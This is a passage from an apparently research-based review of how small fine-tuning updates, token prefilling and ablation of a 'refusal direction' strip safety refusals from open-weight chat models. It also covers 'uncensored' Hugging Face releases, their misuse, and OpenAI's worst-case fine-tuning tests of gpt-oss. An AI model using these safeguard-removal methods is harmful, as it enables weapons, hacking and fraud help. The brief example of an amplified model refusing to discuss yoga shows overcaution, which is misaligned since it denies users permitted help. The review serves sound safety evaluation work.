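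Yang and colleagues also used tests that require written working. Scores on school mathematics fell in seven of their eight models, by up to 3.0 points, while the MMLU scores of the two Llama models changed by less than half a point. The falls in mathematics are small, but Volkov also found losses in mathematics, and larger ones, in Llama 3.

A model's multiple-choice scores can also fall while its written answers improve. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on legal tasks before and after training on 100 harmful examples. Its score fell from 70.9 to 59.8 percent on a yes-or-no task about causation, but rose from 12.5 to 21.4 percent on a written-answer task about a company's liability. Its score on a general conversation test fell from 8.00 to 7.46 out of 10.

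General tests of either kind don't show how well a model performs a particular harmful task, such as breaking into a computer system. None of the four 2023 papers measured hacking or laboratory skills before and after removing refusals.

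## Why a small update removes refusals

Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on ten examples, with five updates to the weights, undid much of Meta's safety training, which had used about 100,000 samples. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why so little fine-tuning is enough. Post-training may change how a model answers without changing its knowledge, safety training may affect little more than the first few words of an answer, or refusal may depend on a small part of the network. These explanations could all be true, but some have stronger evidence than others.

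### Style and knowledge

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it only which formats to use when interacting with users. If so, a few good examples should turn a base model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43 percent of the time. They generally preferred its answers to those of a 65B model trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

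Thirteen of the 1,000 pairs contained a full or partial refusal. After training, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. A handful of examples can therefore start to teach refusal, just as a handful can remove it. Meta's much larger effort made refusals more reliable, but it evidently did not make them hard to undo.

On this view, a refusal is one format among many, and fine-tuning on harmful answers only has to teach the model to answer harmful requests in the format it already uses for everything else. This is consistent with the nearly unchanged scores on knowledge tests and with Volkov's finding that Llama 3 without refusals still could not recite lyrics it had not memorised. The hypothesis would be doubtful if a short training run gave a model knowledge that pre-training had not supplied, or if removing refusals regularly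 destroyed knowledge.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) supports the hypothesis by comparing base and chat models. At most positions in an answer, both rank the same token first. They differ mainly on stylistic words and safety disclaimers, and they differ more early in an answer.

However, the hypothesis is loosely worded. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that its supporters never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They also rely on different kinds of evidence, since some adapt a model with few examples, some change few weights, and others use only a prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. The hypothesis also explains what survives the removal of refusals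 better than it explains why removal takes so few steps.

### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the 2023 study with ten examples, gives a more specific explanation. It calls safety alignment shallow if the alignment changes a base model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal.

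To measure this, they took the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study and had an altered GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran the chat model and its base model through the same answers, one token at a time. At each position $k$ they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

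Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, $v$ runs over all possible tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to $v$. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model gives a refusing first token a probability of 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is then about 2.0. If the chat model gives a token later in the answer a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.5, the divergence at that position is only 0.02.

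For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the chat model diverged from the base model far more at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones. Once the answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

A divergence doesn't show which of two models is safer, so the researchers also changed how answers began. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4 percent, and a longer apology lowered it to 2.1 percent. The pre-training data presumably contained many refusals, from which the model learned how they continue. Llama 2-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer unaided, but it did so 42.1 percent of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of one, and 57.0 percent of the time when they supplied forty. Even with forty tokens,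 43 percent of its answers were not harmful, so some of the protection probably lies beyond the opening.

Ordinary safety training mostly changes how a model opens its response. Annotators do not write answers that begin to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same result from the training loss. After a refusing first phrase, the base model already predicts a refusing continuation, so the later tokens add little to the gradient.

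Fine-tuning on harmful answers reverses this process. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers and found that the loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the model had learned to begin a refusal. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

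### Protecting the opening

If the opening matters this much, keeping it fixed should stop the attack. The 2025 group tested this by changing the fine-tuning loss so that the gradient at each position $t$ has an extra weight:

$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \left[\log \pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in Meta's reward-model loss, and both probabilities depend on the request and the earlier tokens. When training starts, the two models are identical and every weight is 1. As training makes a token more likely than it was in the original chat model, its weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster where $\beta_t$ is larger. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely as it was in the original model, its weight falls to 0.02 at the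 third position and to 0.89 at the twentieth.

These are the percentages of harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the opening protected:

| Training data | Llama 2-Chat 7B, ordinary → protected | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary → protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 → 4.6 | 81.6 → 1.9 |
| Obedience examples | 79.5 → 8.1 | 83.6 → 9.1 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 → 3.2 | 2.0 → 2.4 |
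| Database queries | 15.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 → 2.0 | 2.9 → 1.7 |

This is good evidence that the attack works by changing the opening of the response. It does not protect downloaded weights, since anyone with a copy can fine-tune it with the ordinary loss.

A second experiment fits the explanation less well. The researchers trained Llama 2-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal, mixed with harmless ones. The share of harmful answers after a forty-token harmful opening fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent, so the alignment had become deeper. The new model resisted fine-tuning slightly better, but training on harmful examples still removed its refusals. If shallow alignment were the only reason a small update removes refusals, this model should have resisted much better.

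The shallowness of refusals is a product of common training methods, and newer models may have less of it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training material and measured how strongly three models suppressed unsafe tokens. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

### A small part of the network

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B for weights that matter for refusing but not for general tasks, and found that they made up about 3 percent of the total. A similar search over ranks, the independent components of each weight matrix, identified about 2.5 percent, or fewer than 100 out of 4,096. Disabling either the weights or the ranks raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90 percent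 in some tests. The loss of general ability was modest but not negligible, with average accuracy on six ordinary tasks staying above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent for the intact 7B model.

Many of the weights a model uses to refuse a request also help it understand the request. When the researchers removed the weights that mattered most for safety, without sparing those that general tasks also needed, accuracy fell to about 35 percent.

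Freezing the sparse set of safety-critical weights during fine-tuning barely protected refusals when Wei and colleagues tried it with harmless Alpaca examples. With 50 examples, 91 percent of harmful requests succeeded whether they froze nothing or nearly half of all the weights, starting with those most important for safety. Freezing two thirds lowered the rate only to 85 percent. Evidently, fine-tuning can also remove refusals by changing other weights. This is evidence against the claim that removal is easy because safety depends on a few weights.

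Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied the model's internal state instead of its weights. As a model processes a token, it represents it as a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. In each of 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, they found one direction in this space that governed refusal. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models answered most harmful requests.

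Suppressing the direction hardly changed general ability. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points; they also fell after fine-tuning by Yang and colleagues. Some TruthfulQA questions are about misinformation and stereotypes, where an honest answer is close to a refusal.

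One result in the same paper is evidence against the idea that a single direction controls refusal. With the direction suppressed, Llama 2-Chat 70B complied with 62.9 percent of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 4.4 percent when it had Meta's default one. Qwen 72B complied with nearly 80 percent either way. If Llama could refuse only through this direction, the system prompt should not have restored so many refusals. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents, and that it may be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

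### What this implies for LoRA

A small LoRA adapter responds to only a few directions in a matrix's input, so it could not remove refusals that depended on thousands of independent directions. Arditi and colleagues showed that a rank-one change to each relevant matrix is enough to suppress the direction they linked to refusal, so even a rank-one adapter could in principle represent this change. This shows that a suitable low-rank update exists, but not that training will find it or that an update has to be low-rank to work.

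Full-parameter fine-tuning can make every change that LoRA can, and many more. If refusal is low-dimensional, the two methods should do about equally well at removing it, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' comparison. A large advantage for full-parameter fine-tuning would have counted against the low-dimensional account, but the lack of one is only weak support, because Hu and colleagues had found a rank of one or two sufficient for quite different tasks. Low dimension explains why LoRA does no worse than full-parameter fine-tuning in a deliberate attack, but not why so few updates are enough, since full-parameter fine-tuning needs just as few. The large gradients at the start of an answer explain that better.

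Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA can differ sharply in their effects when the training data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples. Its rate of harmful answers was 6.2 percent before training, 75.4 percent after full-parameter fine-tuning and 2.4 percent after LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 71.2 percent for full-parameter fine-tuning and 44.8 percent for LoRA, so LoRA's advantage shrank with more training.

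This is the opposite of what the 2023 study and Zong and colleagues found, and the training settings may be responsible. The full-parameter run on 100 examples also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the model had lost much more than its refusals. The result for Qwen2.5 7B is easier to interpret, because full-parameter fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by less than five points but raised its rate of harmful answers from 7.3 to 63.6 percent. With LoRA on the same number of examples, the rate was 4.5 percent.

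### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the claim that one direction governs refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found several directions that control refusal independently, so that intervening on one leaves the others unaffected. They also found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal. Their more precise search for directions reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40 percent on average, so part of the drop in earlier work came from the choice of direction.

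Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to requests that are harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. The model refused more of everything, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it worded the refusal. Suppressing the direction for harmful requests removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were unanswerable for other reasons.

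Both papers correct the geometry, but refusals are no harder to remove as a result. A handful of directions is very few in a space with thousands of dimensions, and someone who wants an uncensored model has no reason to mind if it still asks for missing details.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). In five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights, they identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. These directions amplified the effects of both harmful and useful training, whereas directions specific to safety should have affected the two differently. When the researchers trained on mathematics mixed with 20 percent harmful material and then removed these directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together.

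The result from Ponkshe and colleagues conflicts with a simple reading of Wei and colleagues, but less with their data, since they too found that the most important safety weights serve general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for safety in the largest changes that alignment makes, whereas Wei and colleagues first set aside everything that serves general ability and examined what remained. A small part of the model can matter only for refusal even if most of what produces refusals also serves general ability.

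### What the model still recognises

Refusing a request involves recognising that it is harmful and then declining it, and several newer papers find that models represent these two steps separately. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. A prompting trick could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers in five model families.

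Recognition of harm also continues past the opening of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points in an answer and examined the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart from that state the further the answer had gone. Safety training may therefore have a shallow effect on the output without the model's recognition of harm being shallow.

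This would help explain why lost refusals are easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. They also copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing over complying. This second result is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the final layer's state directly determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage was.

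### Losing refusals to harmless data

Conversation summaries used as training data contain no instructions to comply with anything harmful, so an explanation of deliberate attacks does not automatically apply to them. The superficial alignment hypothesis partly explains why such harmless data can weaken refusals, since a dataset like Alpaca teaches a format in which nearly every request gets an answer. It does not explain why training on summaries weakens refusals more than training on mathematics does.

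The low-dimensional account at first seems to predict that harmless training should be safe. If 100 directions out of 8 billion mattered for safety, a random update would put only about one part in 80 million of its squared length into them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that real updates are not random and do not keep to a straight line. Even if training starts out at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the loss can bend its path towards them. The distance moved into them then grows with the square of training time $t$, and the damage with the square of that distance:

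$$\text{damage} \propto (t^2)^2 = t^4$$

Doubling the length of a short training run would multiply the damage by 16. The theorem applies only early in training and only if the curvature points that way. The researchers could not measure this because the computation takes too much compute, so they tested a simpler score for the overlap between an update and the sensitive directions. The score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones under full-parameter fine-tuning, but not clearly under LoRA. The theory also does not explain the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw when training continued.

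The first-token account has the most direct evidence for harmless data, because Qi and colleagues tested it there. When they trained Llama 2-Chat on summaries, protecting the first tokens of its responses prevented most of the loss of refusals, while the quality score for the summaries fell only from 51.7 to 50.1.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) also locates the change at the start of the answer, using the models' internal states. It covers 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on five harmless datasets, mostly with LoRA. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal state to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in every version, even those that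 complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the internal states for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, most of all for the requests the model then answered.

The models still detected the harm, but this had less influence on how they began to reply. None of these accounts explains why the same harmless datasets weakened refusals in Llama 2-Chat but barely affected those in Gemma, so the loss remains unpredictable.

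## Published models without refusals

Palisade Research kept its BadLlama models private, but since the spring of 2023 hobbyists had been publishing chat models that rarely refuse. They called these models "uncensored" and put them on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them. Most of the early ones had never been trained to refuse, whereas BadLlama was made by removing refusals from a model that had been.

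### Two routes

The first route starts from a base model. In early 2023, small developers often taught base models to converse by training them on answers from ChatGPT, some of which were refusals. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford describes removing the refusals from the WizardLM dataset, along with answers he considered biased, and training a base model on the rest using the WizardLM developers' method. The resulting model could follow instructions, but its fine-tuning data contained few refusals.

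Filters of this kind usually search for stock phrases, so they miss refusals worded differently, as do the keyword tests that researchers use to count refusals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 227 such phrases in the filtering scripts behind 12 public datasets. Refusals left in the training data may be one reason WizardLM-uncensored still refused 13 percent of the AdvBench instructions on the first try. Another may be that base models pick up some refusals from web text.

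The second route is to train a finished chat model to answer requests it used to refuse, as the four papers of 2023 did. People can also remove refusals by editing the model's weights directly, without training.

Only the second route shows anything about how durable a developer's safety training is. BadLlama's lead author, Pranav Gade, conceded this in an online discussion, calling success from a base model "admittedly unsurprising". He thought his own model was more helpful and more pleasant to talk to than the public one, though he based this on only a handful of conversations.

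### From Vicuna to Llama 3

Hartford's essay lists four models: WizardLM in three sizes and one version of Wizard-Vicuna. He adapted a script that somebody else had written to filter Vicuna's data, so he was not the first. Palisade compared a later WizardLM-uncensored, trained on Llama 2, with BadLlama. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, a grant and asked for no stake in return, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. The firm did not say how much it gave.

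In the BadLlama paper, Gade and colleagues list guardrail-free public versions of Vicuna (7B, 13B and 30B), Falcon (7B and 40B) and Llama 2 (7B and 70B). They conclude that a small number of developers are committed to removing guardrails and would also remove them from more capable models.

That prediction came true. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and by Volkov's count, a high-quality version of the 70B model without refusals was public 20 days later. Its maker had edited the weights of Meta's chat model, so this time someone had actually undone the developer's safety training. Volkov adds that most open-weight models have no safety training to undo.

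### How many there are

There is no exact count of published models without refusals, because makers do not always say how they produced a model and testing every model is impractical. Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in mid-2024. Lin and colleagues estimate that each takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing them all on one machine would take more than 13 years. Researchers therefore identify models without refusals by their names, tags and descriptions.

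Besides Lin and colleagues, three sources give recent totals: *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), by Sokhansanj; *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs; and *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, published by WYSU.

| Source | Counted up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including base models and compressed copies | 11,598 |
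| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching search words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models published since January 2024 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models whose refusals somebody removed by editing weights | Over 6,000 |

The largest total requires the most caution because Lin and colleagues counted any model without safeguards, whether or not anyone had altered it. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are unmodified base or chat models, and these seven account for about two fifths of all downloads in the study. The model with nearly 20 million downloads, which they present as evidence of how widely people use uncensored models, is the ordinary base model of Mistral 7B. About three quarters of the total are compressed copies.

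10a Labs separated original models from copies, which makes its figures more useful. But it used a single language model to sort them, and nobody checked the results against human judgement.

All the sources agree that the number of these models has grown quickly. Lin and colleagues found 42 new models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 originals a month until automated removal tools arrived in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Before these tools, removing refusals required some knowledge of a model's internals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that by July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking guardrails.

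LoRA was the usual training method. Lin and colleagues found 562 models whose makers said how they had trained them, and 492 of these used LoRA or QLoRA.

Models published as "uncensored" still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for five unaltered ones. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of uncensored models, which answered 69.3 percent of prompts without a refusal phrase. These rates are well below those the 2023 researchers reported for their own models, which suggests that the typical hobbyist release removes refusals less thoroughly, although the tests differ.

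### How many people use them

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories he studied, though nearly a tenth of them had no download figures. By comparison, a single ordinary chat model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, since someone who rents a new machine each week downloads the same model again each time.

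*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) lists monthly downloads in September 2024 for an uncensored chat version of Llama 2 7B and for Meta's own chat model. The uncensored version had 1,257, while Meta's had 627,494, about 500 times as many. This ratio may not be typical, because it comes from a single pair of models that were already old by then.

Activity is concentrated in a few accounts. The five largest accounts made up 60.6 percent of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked, while 61 percent of the 1,055 producers that 10a Labs identified had published only one model.

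### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's rules mostly concern what a model is for. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a policy-tracking site, describes absolute bans on illegal content and sexual material involving minors. Users must take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that others could use to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The policy also restricts content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", and the company can act case by case on models outside the listed categories.

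It is hard to tell whether these rules allow a model that has only lost its refusals. Such a model would write malicious code if asked, but so would many base models. In practice, the company seems to judge models by their stated purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that it removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left up many others without guardrails, and he questions whether it is following its own policy. Lin and colleagues say that the company acts only after users report a model.

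They also say that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5 percent of the models on their list as violations, but this misreads the label, "Not For All Audiences". Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes it as a tag that helps people avoid violent and sexual content they did not ask for. The tag is closer to an age rating than to a finding that a model broke the rules.

Stricter enforcement would have a limited effect, because copies spread. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified were also on at least one of five other hosting sites. 10a Labs argues that deleting an original does little once other accounts have compressed and republished it. It also reports that three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. Removing those accounts would affect far more models than pursuing makers one at a time, at least until somebody else started producing the copies.

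### The makers' case

Hartford accepts that refusals are right for a public chatbot and says that spreading instructions for bombs is not a worthy goal, but he argues against refusals in models that people run themselves. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers inherit its values, which he regards as those of American popular culture with a progressive slant, and he thinks every political and religious group should be able to have its own model. He also argues that refusals interfere with lawful uses, such as novels with murderers in them, erotic role-play between adults, and plain curiosity about how dangerous things work.

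He also appeals to ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He argues that anyone who wants to build different values into a model needs to start from one without built-in refusals.

Outside evidence supports some of this. Meta found in tests that more safety data made Llama 2-Chat refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) compared the content policies of major chatbots with the international standard for free expression and found that they did not match it. But the review covered disinformation, misinformation and hate speech, so its conclusion does not extend to requests for help with a weapon.

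Security work is the strongest practical reason for publishing models without refusals, because people who test a company's defences need a model that will discuss attacks. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media reported in September 2026 that an American start-up was selling access to an altered Chinese open-weight model for such testing, about a month after the original came out. The start-up still blocks sexual content involving children and text about self-harm.

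The ownership argument justifies altering a model on one's own computer, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't cover publishing the result, which puts the model on other people's computers too. The cultural argument is also incomplete. A reader commenting on Hartford's essay asked how he could recognise a biased answer without adding a bias of his own, which the essay doesn't address.

### The critics' case and the record of misuse

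Critics point out that an uncensored model is as useful to a fraudster as to a novelist. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford published a rebuttal along these lines that he had asked GPT-4 to write. He allowed that both sides had some validity but called his own argument stronger. In July 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that people could easily retrain such a chatbot to produce endless variations on a lie, according to First Amendment Coalition's summary of a *New York Times* article. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, raised a newer worry, telling NPR that some altered models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further.

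There is plenty of evidence of actual misuse for sexual role-play, but little for serious crime. Lin and colleagues found 52 commercial and free websites running on models from their list, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They class 43 of the 52 as malicious, but that count includes every erotic role-play site, and much of that material is legal. In a plainly worse case, a role-play site with more than 14,000 active users reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse, and some users found ways around its rules when it began removing the prompts.

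Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 programs on GitHub that used these models. The reviewers judged 14 (6 percent) malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or stories. 10a Labs later used a language model to classify 1,643 programs and labeled 411 (25 percent) malicious. Its sample is larger and the definitions differ, so the gap may be only partly real. A program's description shows what its author intended, not whether anyone used it to commit a crime.

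Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned such models on three underground forums. Most of the listings were advertisements. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study with the same lead author, named four uncensored models in its account of criminal chatbot services. Two were OpenAI models available only through the company's servers, so criminals were not relying on open weights alone.

WYSU's report calls the evidence of criminal use anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for removing refusals to another member who wanted to make scam calls. The claim is unverified, and the recommendation may not have led to any calls. Neither case shows that an uncensored model enabled a crime that would otherwise have failed. But these models run on private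 machines, so no company has a record of their use, and investigators would probably miss many such cases if they existed.

### What this meant for the 2023 papers

Models without refusals, including a 70B version of Llama 2, were already public, which weakens the charge that the four papers created a new danger. Sokhansanj links jumps in the number of new uncensored models to the release of open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Mistral's, not to research papers.

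Filtered models also support the claim that others would have removed refusals anyway, though less directly than the BadLlama paper implies. They showed that people wanted a chatbot without refusals and were willing to make one. Interconnects drew the same conclusion that autumn and expected the demand to last. But filtered models did not show that Meta's safety training could be removed from a finished chat model for $200, which was the papers' own contribution. The altered Llama 3 of 2024 is better evidence, because its maker did exactly what the researchers had said people would do.

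The same example is a reason not to dismiss the risk of publishing methods. Hobbyists got the weight-editing method from published research on the direction that governs refusal, and by May 2026 models made with it outnumbered all other kinds without guardrails on Hugging Face. The BadLlama paper contained much less that they could use. Gade at first wanted to say only that removal was possible, but added the cost because it strengthened the argument without revealing much about the method.

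## Testing and protecting models before release

Lermen and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should assess what hostile fine-tuning could do to a model before publishing its weights. The usual safety test measured refusals only on the finished chat model. In August 2025 OpenAI tested the effects of hostile fine-tuning on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and published the results.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

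Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker could teach the model new skills as well as remove its refusals, so the company tried both.

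One version had only its refusals removed, through reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. Other versions received further training, either on biology tasks with access to a web browser or on 264 hacking challenges with access to a command line. OpenAI kept the altered weights private and described the training only in outline.

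Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" risk level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing gpt-oss would add to that of models anyone could already download.

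In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

Testing a model with its refusals intact can understate what it is able to do. One of the internal tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20 percent on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

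Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly.

According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. If anything, this supports their view that the release added little risk. They acknowledge that under this kind of marginal comparison, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than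 the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step.

### What the outside reviewers could see

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR counts eight, with one urgent recommendation only partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not say what they were. Outsiders therefore cannot check the published scores against the level that would have counted as too dangerous.

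The review was also narrow: OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

### The gap between two versions of a model

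OpenAI's study required a large budget and in-house training methods. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper test that any developer can run. Their software removes a model's refusals and scores the model before and after:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Most of the test's questions are harmless. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when the refusals are removed.

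The researchers tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion weights, and five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by editing out the direction linked to refusal, but could not apply the second method to the 405B model. Compliance in the Llama models typically rose from under 5 percent to as much as 95 percent, while accuracy barely changed.

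In biology, the smallest Llama model was about 55 percent accurate and the largest about 85 percent. If removing refusals raised compliance from 5 to 95 percent in both, the gap between their scores before and after removal would be 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. The measured gap grew with model size in both families. With refusals intact, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no change as the models became more knowledgeable.

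The exact values are less reliable than the trend. A model that answered every question at random would still score about 0.25, because each question has four choices. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Much of the smallest model's 55 percent could therefore come from such shortcuts.

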